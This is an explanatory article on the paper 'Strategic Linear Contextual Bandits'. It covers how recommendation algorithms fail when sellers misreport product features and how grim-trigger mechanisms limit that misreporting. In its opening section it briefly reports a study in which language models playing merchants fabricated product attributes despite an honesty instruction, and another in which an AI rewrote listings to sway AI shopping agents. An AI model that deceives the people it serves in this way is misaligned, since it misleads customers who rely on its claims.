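# "Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits" by Kleine Buening, Saha, Dimitrakakis and Xu

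## What problem does the paper pose, and why do ordinary algorithms fail at it?

A seller on an online marketplace can often get a product recommended more by changing its listed attributes without changing the product. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* studies how a recommendation algorithm can still choose well when every seller can gain by doing this. Thomas Kleine Buening (Alan Turing Institute), Aadirupa Saha (Apple), Christos Dimitrakakis (University of Neuchâtel) and Haifeng Xu (University of Chicago) wrote the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine learning conference.

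Sellers adapt to the systems that rank them. Amazon sellers used to cram keywords into their titles, and Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2025) reports that they now rewrite listings in conversational language for Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant. Most of this is probably harmless, but wording affects sales. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had an AI system rewrite a product's description in a mock shop whose customers were AI agents. The product's market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on which model did the shopping, though only a quarter of the experiments showed a significant gain. Sellers also commonly invent product details, at least in simulation. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models compete as merchants. Under competitive pressure,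 the models made up product attributes at rates of 63–80%, despite a standing instruction to be honest.

### Bandits and linear rewards

The paper builds on the bandit problem, a standard model of learning by trial and error. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of K options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and receives a reward. It never sees what reward the other arms would have given, so it has to divide its rounds between arms that have done well so far and arms it knows little about. The usual measure of failure is regret, the total reward lost compared with choosing the best arm in every round. The average loss per round goes to zero if regret grows more slowly than T (sublinear regret), but stays roughly constant if regret grows in proportion to T (linear regret).

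In a contextual bandit, the learner also sees a description of each arm before it chooses. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used this setup to recommend articles on Yahoo's front page in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. Each article was an arm, the reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and the context was a list of numbers summarising both the reader and the article. The context lets the learner apply what it learns about one article to similar ones, which matters when articles come and go daily. On a dataset of more than 33 million events, their algorithm, LinUCB, drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored context.

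Like LinUCB, "Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits" uses a linear reward model. Each context is a vector x of d numbers, and its expected reward, written ⟨θ*, x⟩, is the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by its weight in a fixed vector θ*. For example, suppose jackets are described by waterproofing and warmth, and customers' weights are θ* = (0.8, 0.6). Jacket A, with context (0.9, 0.3), has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.9. Jacket B, with context (0.4, 0.3), has an expected reward of 0.5. A learner normally is not given θ* and estimates it from the rewards it collects.

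### The game between the learner and the arms

All of this takes for granted that the contexts are true. In the strategic version somebody owns each arm, and the owner supplies the context. The learner begins by committing publicly to an algorithm. Then, in every round, each arm privately observes its true context, for example how relevant it is to the customer who has just arrived, and reports a context to the learner. The report may be the truth or anything else. The learner sees only the reports and selects one arm. It receives

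reward = ⟨θ*, true context of the selected arm⟩ + random noise.

A seller can thus change what the learner sees but not what the customer gets. Calling a jacket waterproof does not keep anyone dry.

Each arm wants to be selected as often as possible. If n(i) is the number of rounds in which the learner selects arm i, and σ is the list of all the arms' strategies, then arm i's utility is its expected number of selections, E[n(i) | σ]. A strategy may be random and may depend on everything the arm has seen so far. Lying does not directly reduce an arm's utility, and the arms don't care about the learner's reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open how much the arms know, so that their guarantees cover the worst case, in which the arms know θ* and observe every selection and reward.

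What will such arms do? The paper assumes that they settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no arm can gain by changing its own alone. Writing σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of all arms except i, this means that for every arm i and every alternative strategy σᵢ′,

E[n(i) | σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ] ≥ E[n(i) | σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ].

An ε-Nash equilibrium relaxes this by subtracting ε from the right-hand side, so an arm may still gain from changing its strategy, but by at most ε selections. With ε = 100 over 10,000 rounds, for instance, an arm could gain at most 100 selections, and many sellers might not bother.

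Strategic regret is ordinary regret measured at an equilibrium. Let μₜ(i) be the true expected reward of arm i in round t. Then

strategic regret = E[ Σₜ ( maxᵢ μₜ(i) − μₜ(arm selected in round t) ) ],

where the arms play a Nash equilibrium under the learner's algorithm. An algorithm may have several equilibria, and the paper asks for guarantees that hold at the worst of them. This is a sensible way to keep score. It judges an algorithm by how well it does after the sellers have worked out how to exploit it, whereas a test on last year's listings would judge it by the behaviour that last year's algorithm encouraged.

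The model has two remaining assumptions. First, true contexts have length at most 1, and the expected rewards of any two arms in the same round differ by at most 1, so total regret can never exceed T. Second, any arm that is worse than the best arm of its round is worse by at least a constant Δ, which does not shrink as T grows and is 0.4 in the example of the two jackets. A worse arm must therefore overstate its value by at least Δ to overtake an honest best arm, so trivial exaggerations are harmless. Within these limits, the true contexts can vary from round to round in any way, even as if an opponent had picked them.

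### Why a greedy learner ends up tossing a coin

It might seem that the learner's trouble is its ignorance of θ*. Proposition 3.3 of the paper rules this out by giving the learner θ* for free. The learner then follows the obvious greedy rule: compute ⟨θ*, reported context⟩ for every arm, select the highest, and break ties at random. With honest arms this rule would be perfect. With strategic arms it suffers linear regret in every equilibrium, on every instance where choosing at random would also suffer linear regret. (The paper calls the remaining instances trivial. If all the jackets are equally good, nobody needs an algorithm.)

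The proof relies on the fact that exactly one vector of length at most 1 has the highest value under θ*. Reporting this vector, the ideal context, is the best possible lie. For the jackets it is (0.8, 0.6), which has a value of 1. If an arm's report scores below the highest report in some round, the greedy rule passes that arm over. Reporting the ideal context would have put it at least in a tie for first, with at least a 1/K chance of selection, so its strategy was not a best reply. If all the arms tie at a score below 1, each has a 1/K chance, and any one of them could have made its selection certain by switching to the ideal context. Some arm can therefore gain by changing its report unless every arm reports the ideal context in every round.

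The arms can't enforce more moderate reports by threatening to retaliate later, because the greedy rule's choices don't depend on earlier rounds. An arm that always reports the ideal context is at least tied for first in every round, so it gets at least T/K selections whatever its rivals do. Since the K arms share only T selections, each gets exactly T/K in equilibrium, and its rivals can't carry out a threat to leave it with less.

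Once every arm reports the same vector, the learner is choosing at random. If the sellers of jackets A and B were both honest, A would be selected in all 10,000 rounds and the learner would lose nothing. But B would never be selected, so its seller claims the ideal context and takes every round from A. A's seller has the better jacket but now has to make the same claim to be selected at all. Each jacket then gets about 5,000 rounds. The learner loses 0.4 each time it picks B, which averages 0.2 a round, or 2,000 over the 10,000 rounds. With 100,000 rounds the loss would be 20,000.

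B promised 1 and delivered about 0.5 thousands of times, which was evidence that it was lying, but the greedy rule ignores the rewards it collects. In this example, a learner that ignored the reports and averaged each arm's rewards would do well, since A is always the better jacket. That stops working when the best arm changes with the customer, which is why people use contexts.

### LinUCB and the defences against corrupted data

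LinUCB does use its rewards, so one might hope for better. In each round it fits an estimate θ̂ of the weights to all the past pairs of reported context and observed reward, by a regression that penalises large weights slightly. It then scores each reported context x by

⟨θ̂, x⟩ + √β · √(xᵀV⁻¹x)

and selects the highest. The matrix V summarises the contexts of the arms selected so far, and β grows roughly as d log T. The added term is large when x points in a direction on which the learner has little data, so an arm gets the benefit of the doubt until the learner has tried it. With honest reports this keeps regret to about d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

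However, LinUCB scores every arm with the same formula, so the earlier argument still applies. In each round some vector maximises the score, and an arm that knows the formula and the data can compute and report that vector, which guarantees it at least a tie for first. The arm's earlier lies may have distorted θ̂, but LinUCB uses the same distorted estimate for every arm. Again the only equilibrium has every arm reporting the top-scoring vector of the round, and LinUCB selects uniformly at random. The regression can't correct this. Jackets A and B report the same vector, and although A's rewards are higher, the regression ignores which arm produced each reward and so treats the difference as noise. The paper's simulations later show LinUCB deteriorating in much this way, and the same four researchers had proved a similar failure in their earlier work on clickbait.

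Algorithms with goals other than minimising regret can have the same weakness. In *MESHA*, Li and Zhong (2026) consider a hiring platform that must name the best candidate after a fixed number of interviews. Leading methods for this task use the candidates' reported features to decide whom to interview. Li and Zhong show that weak candidates can coordinate their reports so that the best candidate gets no interviews.

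Existing work on bandits with falsified data is a natural place to look for a method. Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2021), in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, allow an attacker who knows everything, including the algorithm and θ*, and who can alter the contexts before the learner sees them. They measure the damage by a budget C, which is the distance between the true and altered contexts, summed over all arms and rounds. If the learner knows a tight upper limit on C, it can enlarge LinUCB's benefit-of-the-doubt term to match, and its regret stays within about d(C + 1)√T. If it doesn't, their RobustBandit algorithm divides the rounds into epochs, restarts LinUCB in each one with a different guess at the budget, and learns which guesses earn more reward. The resulting guarantee is weaker, with a main term of √d · (C + 1) · T^(3/4).

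Those guarantees are useful when C is small. In their experiments, Ding and colleagues set C = 100 over a million rounds with 20 arms. A single report can be off by at most 2, so as few as 50 lies of the largest size, among 20 million reports, would use up this budget. The guarantees stop being useful when sellers lie in every round. In the jacket example, A's report is off by about 0.32 and B's by 0.5, so C grows by about 0.82 a round and reaches roughly 8,200 after 10,000 rounds. Multiplying that by √T = 100 already gives a bound of 820,000, but regret cannot exceed 10,000. The bound is uninformative once C reaches about 100, which for two arms means an average error of only 0.005 per report.

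A tighter analysis would not make the approach work. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), Ding and colleagues' dependence on C is not optimal, and the best rate for corrupted linear contextual bandits is d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors. This is an improvement when C is modest, but nothing in the strategic model limits C. When every arm lies in every round, C grows in proportion to T, so dC is linear too. By Proposition 3.3, RobustBandit's equilibrium regret is itself linear, not just the bound on it. The algorithm is still LinUCB with a larger bonus, so the arms' best response is still to report whatever scores highest.

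Methods of this kind take the amount of lying as given and try to limit its effect. That may be the best anyone can do against an attacker who wants to cause damage. But a seller only wants to be selected, and the learner decides who is selected, so it can influence whether lying helps the seller.

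## How can a learner discourage exaggeration without paying for honesty?

The learner in this model cannot use payments or fines, such as charging a seller for each disappointed customer. It can only choose which arm to select, but it deals with the same arms for T rounds, so it can make later selections depend on whether earlier reports were true.

Kleine Buening and colleagues first solve this problem for a learner that knows θ*. The greedy rule fails even with this knowledge, but knowing θ* lets the learner turn each report into one number, the promised reward ⟨θ*, reported context⟩, and compare it with the reward it receives. A lie matters only if it changes the promised reward. If a seller overstates a jacket's warmth and understates its waterproofing so that the two errors cancel, the promised reward is still correct and the lie has no effect.

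### Without noise, one lie is enough

The paper's appendix gives a simple algorithm, Mechanism 3, for the case where rewards contain no noise, so that selecting an arm reveals its true value exactly. In every round, the learner selects an arm and permanently excludes it if the reward differs from the promise. Until the last K + 1 rounds, the learner selects the remaining arm with the highest promise. In the last K + 1 rounds, it picks at random among the remaining arms, regardless of how much they promise.

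The random rounds at the end make exclusion a real threat. Take the two jackets, with A worth 0.9 and B worth 0.5 in every round. An honest B never wins a greedy round, so without the random rounds its seller could claim the ideal context, win one round and lose nothing by being excluded. With two arms there are three random rounds, and an honest B can expect 1.5 selections from them, so lying gains one selection but gives up 1.5 on average. With K arms, an exaggerating arm gains at most one selection, because it is excluded after the first round it wins by lying. It gives up at least (K + 1)/K selections on average, which is always more than one.

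Honesty is therefore weakly dominant, at least when arms can lie only by exaggerating. No exaggeration does better than the truth, whatever the other arms report. The learner loses nothing in the greedy rounds and at most 1 in each random round, so its regret is at most K + 1 in every equilibrium. For the jackets, the regret is about 0.6, however large T is.

Real rewards are noisy, so a reward of 0.5 after a promise of 0.9 could be due to a lie or bad luck. For example, a customer may return a jacket that was exactly as described. A learner that excluded arms at the first mismatch would soon exclude all of them, including the honest ones.

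Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that, because of noise, no algorithm can combine sublinear regret with exact incentive compatibility, meaning that honesty is an exact Nash equilibrium. They argue informally that low regret requires the learner's choices to depend on the reports, so in some round a losing arm could have improved its chances by reporting something else. If the arm lies in that round and tells the truth in all the others, the learner sees one disappointing reward, which noise could easily explain, and the arm keeps what it gained.

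A learner can punish lies without detecting them. It could let every shortfall, honest or not, slightly reduce an arm's later selections, so that a lie loses the arm more selections on average than it gains. It is plausible that no scheme of this kind keeps regret sublinear, but nobody has proved it. *COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) does not provide a counterexample, because it calls its algorithm incentive-compatible but proves only that honesty is an approximate equilibrium.

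### The Greedy Grim Trigger Mechanism

Even if the learner can't detect an individual lie, it can keep a running account, as the Greedy Grim Trigger Mechanism (GGTM) does. The name comes from the theory of repeated games, where a player using a grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects forever.

In each round, GGTM selects the arm with the highest promised reward among those it has not excluded. It adds the promise to one running total for that arm and the observed reward to another. After the arm's n-th selection, GGTM excludes it for all remaining rounds if

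total promised reward > total observed reward + 2√(n log T),

where log is the natural logarithm. If GGTM ever excludes every arm, it stops selecting and earns nothing for the rest of the game.

The last term is an allowance for bad luck. Over n selections, good and bad luck partly cancel, so their sum typically grows like √n. The total from a steady exaggeration grows in proportion to n, so it eventually exceeds any allowance of this form.

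With T = 10,000 rounds, the allowance after n selections of an arm is about 6.07√n. An arm that overstates its value by δ in every round exceeds it, on average, once nδ > 6.07√n, or n > (6.07/δ)². This takes about 147 selections for an overstatement of 0.5 and about 921 for one of 0.2. An overstatement of 0.05 would take more than 14,700 selections, which is more than the game's 10,000 rounds.

Good luck can also raise an arm's observed rewards by up to 2√(n log T), hiding that much exaggeration, and the allowance permits the same amount again. By Lemma D.1 of the paper, an arm that has not been eliminated has therefore overstated by at most 4√(n log T) in total. For T = 10,000 this is about 12.14√n, so a lucky arm that overstates by 0.5 each time might last 590 selections instead of 147. The lemma holds unless the noise is extreme, which according to the paper has a probability of at most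 1/T², or one in 100 million here. The same bound applies to the risk of eliminating an honest arm, since only extreme bad luck can make its promises exceed its rewards by more than the allowance.

Suppose A's seller is honest and B's is not. To win a round, B's seller must promise slightly more than 0.9, which overstates B's value by about 0.4. GGTM excludes B after selecting it about 230 times on average, and shows A from then on. The learner loses about 92 over the 10,000 rounds, compared with 2,000 under the plain greedy rule.

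B's seller has still gained from lying, with 230 selections instead of none. GGTM limits how much a seller can gain by lying, but it does not make honesty the best strategy.

### What the mechanism guarantees

By Theorem 4.1, if all arms are honest under GGTM, no arm can gain more than on the order of √(T log T) selections by changing its strategy. Honesty is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium, and ε becomes negligible relative to T as T grows. While the arms are honest, the learner selects the best arm in every round unless the noise is extreme, so its regret is at most 1/T.

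The proof limits how many rounds an arm can steal by deviating from honesty. When every arm is honest, each gets the rounds in which it is the best. If one arm deviates, the learner can still choose its honest rivals, so to take a round from a better rival the arm must promise at least that rival's true value. It must therefore overstate its own value by at least the gap between them, which is never less than Δ. Lemma D.1 caps the total overstatement at 4√(n log T), and n cannot exceed T, so the arm can steal at most (4/Δ)√(T log T) rounds.

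For Δ = 0.4, this allows about 3,000 stolen rounds out of 10,000, or 30%, and about 37,000 out of a million, or under 4%. Frequently selected arms account for much of this, because an arm's allowance grows with all its selections, including the honest ones. An arm that has been honest for 5,000 rounds has an allowance of about 430. If it then exaggerates by 0.4 each round, it can steal nearly 1,200 rounds before GGTM excludes it, while a new arm exaggerating by the same amount can steal 230.

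An approximate equilibrium is also a weak prediction of what sellers will do. The owner of jacket B has no sales to lose and every reason to take the 230. Theorem 4.2 therefore drops the supposition that arms are honest and bounds the regret in every exact Nash equilibrium under GGTM, whatever lies it involves. Up to a constant, the bound is

√(KT log T) + K²√(KT log T).

The first term covers rounds in which the best arm has not been eliminated. If GGTM selects another arm, that arm's reported value was at least as high as the best arm's reported value, which was at least the best arm's true value. The learner's loss in that round is therefore at most the amount by which the selected arm overstated its value. Summing the bound from Lemma D.1 over all arms gives at most 4√(KT log T), and the sum is largest when the arms are selected equally often.

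The second term covers rounds in which GGTM has already excluded the best arm, a loss that results from the threat of exclusion. The learner loses nothing by excluding an arm that is always inferior, like jacket B. But when the best arm depends on the customer, an arm with a record of exaggeration may be the best one for a later customer. The learner would then gain by readmitting it but has to refuse, because arms that expected to be readmitted would have no reason to limit their exaggeration. The loss can be as much as 1 in every such round, so the proof must show that arms don't let themselves be excluded while they still have many rounds ahead in which they would be the best choice.

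It does so by comparing two counts. Write L for √(KT log T), ignoring constants.

An arm that switched to honest reporting would not be eliminated, and its rivals' limited overstatements could take only about L of the rounds in which it is the best arm. An equilibrium strategy must do at least as well as honest reporting, so every arm gets at least the number of rounds in which it is the best, minus about L.

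Until an arm is excluded, each of its K − 1 rivals also gets at most L fewer selections than it has best rounds. The arm can therefore take at most (K − 1)L selections from its rivals, so its total before exclusion is at most the number of its own best rounds in that period plus (K − 1)L.

The lower count includes all of the arm's best rounds, while the upper count includes only those before its exclusion. Both can hold only if the arm has at most about KL best rounds left when GGTM excludes it. Summing over the K arms gives the second term, K²L.

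The bound is sublinear in T but informative only when T is large. Even without the constant and the logarithm, K²√(KT) is smaller than T only if T is larger than K⁵, which is 100,000 rounds for ten sellers and ten billion for a hundred. Kleine Buening and colleagues believe that the factor K² is not optimal.

Theorem 4.2 would be vacuous if GGTM had no equilibrium, which is possible when arms can choose among infinitely many reports. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore suggest making the choice of arm slightly random, with probabilities proportional to exp(T × promised reward). Each arm's utility is then continuous, so a standard theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

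### Saving up credit by under-reporting

Both theorems assume that no arm ever understates its value. The paper's appendix gives a reason an arm might do so, even though a seller would seem to have little to gain from making a product look worse than it is.

Let contexts be single numbers and θ* = 1, so that an arm's context is its value. Arm 1 is worth 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds. Arm 2 is always worth 1/4 and reports this honestly. If arm 1 is also honest, GGTM selects it only in odd rounds. Suppose instead that arm 1 always reports 1/2, like a seller who describes a specialist hiking jacket as fairly good for everybody. This is the highest report in every round, so GGTM always selects arm 1. Arm 1's average value is also 1/2, so GGTM has no more reason to exclude it than to exclude an honest arm. In each even round, the learner gets 0 instead of the 1/4 it would get from arm 2.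 Its total loss over T rounds is T/8, which grows linearly and reaches 1,250 after 10,000 rounds.

In odd rounds, the arm can promise much less than it delivers and still be selected. It uses the accumulated surplus to offset its exaggeration in even rounds.

Theorem 4.1 is meant to limit how much an arm can gain by deviating when the other arms are honest. Here arm 2 is honest throughout, yet arm 1 gains T/2 selections by deviating, far more than √(T log T). Even the approximate truthfulness guarantee therefore holds only among strategies that never under-report.

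The proof uses the assumption in one easily missed step. It needs to bound the overstatement in the stolen rounds, but Lemma D.1 bounds the sum over all the rounds in which the arm was selected. So the proof replaces the first sum with the second:

overstatement in stolen rounds ≤ overstatement in all selected rounds.

This is valid if the added terms are zero or positive, but here they are negative. Over 10,000 rounds, arm 1 overstates by 1/2 in 5,000 stolen rounds, so the left side is 2,500. It understates by 1/2 in the other 5,000, which brings the right side to 0.

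The trick works under modest conditions, although Kleine Buening and colleagues describe such situations as special cases. Suppose an arm leads its honest rivals by 0.1 in its good rounds, trails by 0.4 in its bad ones, and can judge both margins. By promising just enough to win, it saves nearly 0.1 in each good round, so roughly four good rounds save enough to steal one bad round. If good and bad rounds both keep coming, the number of stolen rounds grows in proportion to T. The trick does require the arm's true value to vary, so it would not work in Li and Zhong's hiring model, which reuses the grim trigger but gives each candidate a fixed true value.

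Under-reporting is also a problem for Mechanism 3, because the proof that honesty is weakly dominant considers only exaggeration. Suppose that in the first round an arm is worth 0.6, while its rival is worth 0 but claims 0.5. In later rounds the rival will be honest and worth much more. If the arm is honest, it wins the first round and then almost nothing. If it claims 0.4 instead, the rival wins the first round, the learner catches the rival's lie, and the arm wins every remaining round. Honesty is therefore not always the best reply, though it is still an exact equilibrium of Mechanism 3, because honest rivals tell no lies for the learner to catch.

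A cleverer trigger might catch the arm that always reports 1/2 if its good and bad rounds strictly alternate, because its rewards then follow a regular pattern, but not if they come in random order. In that case the reports and rewards look the same as in a second market, where the arm really is worth 1/2 in every round and its reward is 1 or 0 on the toss of a coin, so no algorithm can tell the two markets apart. To stop the arm from gaining by the trick in the first market, the learner would have to select it in at most about half the rounds. In the second market, the learner would then pass over an honest arm in the other half, losing 1/4 each time, which again adds up to T/8.

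Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest checking the variance of the rewards as well as their total. Suppose the learner knows that the noise is normal with variance 1. If an arm reports 1/2 while its true value swings between 0 and 1, its rewards have a variance of 1.25 around its reports, and the learner could exclude it for that. They have not analysed such a mechanism and expect technical difficulties.

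A variance check would also be slow to detect modest lies. Misreporting by 0.5 in either direction adds 0.25 to the variance, which is two standard errors after about 130 selections. Misreporting by 0.1 adds only 0.01, which takes about 80,000 selections to reach two standard errors. The learner also has to know the variance of the noise beforehand. When the reward is a click, worth 1 or 0, the check can't detect these lies. For example, every reward is 1/2 away from a report of 1/2, whether the arm is honest or not.

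## How can it work when the learner does not know what predicts reward?

GGTM needs the weights θ* in every round to turn reports into promised rewards. A real platform has to estimate these weights from past rewards and from reports the sellers write themselves.

### Why the true weights are out of reach

Suppose jacket A's seller reports waterproofing 0.6 and warmth 0.7 instead of 0.9 and 0.3. Both contexts predict a reward of 0.9 under θ* = (0.8, 0.6), so the lie would not affect GGTM. But a regression on such reports would credit warmth with sales that came from waterproofing.

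More data does not solve this. Suppose every seller swaps the warmth and waterproofing numbers in every report. The regression then converges to the weights (0.6, 0.8), which predict every reward correctly apart from noise. The learner would see the same data if customers really had these weights and all the sellers were honest, so no statistical test can distinguish the two cases.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that learning θ* is probably hopeless, but also unnecessary. To choose well, the learner only has to predict which jacket will bring the higher reward, and the wrong weights do this perfectly when applied to the swapped reports. Each swapped report of jacket A is off by about 0.85, which makes the corruption budget roughly 8,500 over 10,000 rounds, but the learner loses no reward as a result.

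### Consistent lies have almost no effect

Let contexts be single numbers and θ* = 1, so that an honest report equals the arm's value. Suppose an arm worth 0.3 always reports 0.6. If the learner runs a separate regression for this arm, the estimated weight converges to 0.5, so the learner predicts 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, just as it would if the arm were honest. The lie helps a little at the start, because LinUCB's exploration bonus is twice as large for a first report of 0.6 as for one of 0.3. After 100 selections, the bonus is only about 4% larger.

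Using a separate regression for each seller also fixes LinUCB's failure with the two jackets. Even when both sellers claim the ideal context, the learner finds that the reward is 0.9 when A reports it and 0.5 when B does. It then selects A, except in rounds when it tries out B.

Corollary E.9 of the paper generalises this. Suppose that for each arm i there is some fixed vector θᵢ, not necessarily θ*, such that in every round

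⟨θᵢ, reported context⟩ = ⟨θ*, true context⟩.

The data from arm i then look like data from an honest arm whose true weights are θᵢ. The learner's estimate for that arm converges to θᵢ, and the usual analysis of LinUCB applies to each arm separately. Regret is at most about d√(KT) in every Nash equilibrium, up to logarithmic factors. The proof doesn't assume that the arms are in equilibrium or rely on any threat of punishment, so the bound holds whatever the arms are trying to achieve.

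An arm benefits from lying only if its lies are inconsistent. Suppose the arm worth 0.3 reports honestly for its first 1,000 selections, which brings its estimated weight to 1, and then doubles its reports to 0.6. At first the learner predicts 0.6 and gets 0.3. The prediction falls to 0.45 after 250 inflated reports and 0.36 after 1,000. By then the learner has over-predicted by about 121 in total. If both phases were a hundred times longer, the total would be a hundred times larger. The regression corrects the lie too slowly to keep regret sublinear, so the learner still needs a threat to deter such lies.

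### The Optimistic Grim Trigger Mechanism

The Optimistic Grim Trigger Mechanism (OptGTM) combines separate regressions with a grim trigger. For each arm i, the learner computes LinUCB's estimate θ̂ᵢ, matrix Vᵢ and factor βᵢ from that arm's own past reports and rewards. It then makes two estimates of the reward for a new report x:

upper = ⟨θ̂ᵢ, x⟩ + √βᵢ · √(xᵀVᵢ⁻¹x)

lower = ⟨θ̂ᵢ, x⟩ − √βᵢ · √(xᵀVᵢ⁻¹x).

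It selects the remaining arm with the highest upper estimate and observes the reward. It then excludes that arm for all remaining rounds if

Σₛ ( ⟨θ̂ₛ, xₛ⟩ − √βₛ · √(xₛᵀVₛ⁻¹xₛ) ) > Σₛ rₛ + 2√(n log T).

Both sums run over the n rounds s in which the learner has selected this arm. In round s, the arm reported xₛ and delivered the reward rₛ, and θ̂ₛ, βₛ and Vₛ are the values for this arm at the start of that round. The left side is a pessimistic total of the rewards predicted from the arm's reports, and the right side is an optimistic total of the rewards it delivered.

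An honest arm will almost certainly not be excluded. When its reports are true, θ* lies within the margin of error of the arm's estimate with high probability. Each lower estimate is then at most the arm's true value, and the observed rewards are extremely unlikely to fall below the true total by more than the allowance. For T = 10,000, the risk of excluding an honest arm is at most about 2 in 100 million.

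The rule also limits a dishonest arm, even though its estimate may be nowhere near θ*. Call the term after the minus sign the margin. An arm still in the game has lower estimates that add up to no more than its observed rewards plus 2√(n log T). Each upper estimate is two margins above the lower one, and good luck can add at most another 2√(n log T). So, unless the noise is extreme,

Σₛ (upper estimateₛ − true valueₛ) ≤ 2 Σₛ marginₛ + 4√(n log T).

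This is Lemma E.3, the counterpart of the limit on exaggeration under GGTM. It needs no assumption about how close the reports are to the truth. The margins add up to at most about d log(T)√n for any sequence of reports. A report in an unfamiliar direction has a large margin, but selecting it adds data in that direction, and there are only d independent directions.

### Separate estimates and old predictions

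Pooling the data would let some arms get others excluded. In the one-number example, suppose four colluding sellers have products worth 0.6 and report 0.3. If they supply nearly all the data, the shared weight approaches 2. The learner then predicts a reward of about 0.8 from an honest fifth seller who reports 0.4, receives only 0.4, and eventually excludes that seller. With separate estimates, the four can distort only their own weights.

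They can still affect the fifth seller indirectly, by taking rounds that would have gone to it. The theorems do not cover collusion in general either, because a Nash equilibrium rules out only gains by one arm acting alone.

The drawback is that the learner can no longer apply what it learns about one arm to another. On Yahoo's front page, for example, the learner would start with no data on each new article, even if it had already shown many similar ones.

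The exclusion rule uses the learner's estimate from each past round, even though the learner has a better one by the end. The latest estimate would make the rule useless because it is fitted to the same rewards that the rule checks. For example, the arm that reported 0.3 a thousand times and then 0.6 a thousand times always delivered 0.3, so its rewards total about 600. The learner's predictions along the way total about 721, which reveals the misreporting. If the learner instead applied its final weight of 0.6 to all 2,000 reports, the predictions would total only 540, and the arm would seem to have delivered more than it promised.

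Even the correct comparison would not exclude this arm in a game of 10,000 rounds, because the excess is 121 and the allowance for bad luck alone is about 271, before the learner subtracts any margins. With phases a hundred times longer, the excess grows a hundredfold but the allowances grow only a little more than tenfold, so the comparison would exclude the arm in a long enough game.

### What Assumption 2 rules out

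Like GGTM's guarantees, those of OptGTM need a restriction on the arms. Assumption 2 requires that in every round

upper estimate for the reported context ≥ true expected reward.

Kleine Buening and colleagues find this assumption intuitive, since no arm would want to under-report its worth. But the upper estimate depends on the arm's past as well as its current report, so the assumption is stronger than it looks.

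The earlier arm worth 1 and 0 in alternate rounds, which fools GGTM by always reporting 1/2, can fool OptGTM by always reporting 1. Its estimated weight converges to 1/2, so the learner predicts 1/2 in every round. The learner selects this arm over an honest rival worth 1/4 in nearly every round, and the rewards match the predictions. The learner's loss again grows like T/8.

This arm never reports itself as worse than it is. It violates Assumption 2 because the learner has come to discount its reports, so in a good round the upper estimate is not much above 1/2 while the true value is 1. By then the arm cannot satisfy the assumption, since contexts have length at most 1 and it is already reporting the maximum. Under GGTM, an arm can always satisfy the corresponding assumption by reporting truthfully, but under OptGTM, an arm that has exaggerated in the past may have no permitted report that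 satisfies Assumption 2.

If an arm's true value varies a lot, the assumption therefore excludes one of the most obvious strategies, which is to claim to be ideal for every customer. Li and Zhong later called OptGTM's assumptions stringent, which seems fair for this one.

### How large the guarantees are

By Theorem 5.1, OptGTM's regret is about d√(KT) when all arms are honest, and no arm can gain more than about d√(KT) selections by deviating. An honest arm may miss up to that many of its best rounds while the learner tries out its rivals, and a dishonest one can steal up to about d√T rounds from honest rivals. Theorem 5.2 covers every Nash equilibrium and gives a bound of about

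d√(KT) + dK²√(KT).

As with GGTM, the K² term covers rounds after the learner has excluded the best arm. Under the conditions of Corollary E.9, the learner almost certainly excludes no arms, so the term disappears.

Without strategic arms, the best possible regret is about d√T. The extra √K in Theorem 5.1 comes from running a separate regression for each arm. Learning about an arm that the learner selects n times adds about d√n to the regret, and the sum over K arms is largest, at d√(KT), when the learner selects each arm T/K times.

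For five arms, five dimensions and 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds come to:

| Algorithm and behaviour of the arms | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, honest arms | d√T | 500 |
| OptGTM, honest arms | d√(KT) | 1,118 |
| OptGTM, any equilibrium with consistent lies | d√(KT) | 1,118 |
| OptGTM, any equilibrium under Assumption 2 | dK²√(KT) | 27,950 |

Regret cannot exceed 10,000 here, so the last bound is uninformative. It falls below T only when T is larger than d²K⁵, which is 78,125 rounds. The proofs also contain a factor of log T, which raises that threshold to about 22 million rounds. The same factor raises the bound for honest arms from 1,118 to about 10,300, so that bound is also uninformative at 10,000 rounds. These are worst-case bounds, and actual regret may be far lower.

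Kleine Buening and colleagues conjectured in the paper's first version, from June 2024, that the best achievable worst-case regret is of order d√(KT), without the factor K². The published version leaves the question open. Corollary E.9 fits the conjecture, but only for consistent lies. If the conjecture is right, the threshold of 78,125 rounds could fall to d²K = 125, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

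### The simulation

The first version of the paper had no experiments. For the published version, Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a market with five sellers and compared OptGTM with LinUCB. Each seller has a true vector of five product features and can report a different vector. Customers arrive at random, each with five features that sellers cannot alter. A fixed function combines the customer's features with the reported product features to form the context the learner sees.

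The sellers start out honest and know nothing about the algorithm. After each epoch of 10,000 rounds, every seller adjusts its reported features by approximate gradient ascent, moving them a small step in the direction that seems to bring more selections. The results are averages over 10 runs of 20 epochs each.

While the sellers are honest, LinUCB has lower regret than OptGTM, as expected of an algorithm that pools its data. LinUCB's regret then rises as the sellers adapt, and by the final epoch it does almost as badly as choosing at random. OptGTM's regret stays at a similar level throughout. The sellers also misreport their features under OptGTM, but this has little effect on which products it selects or how often each seller wins.

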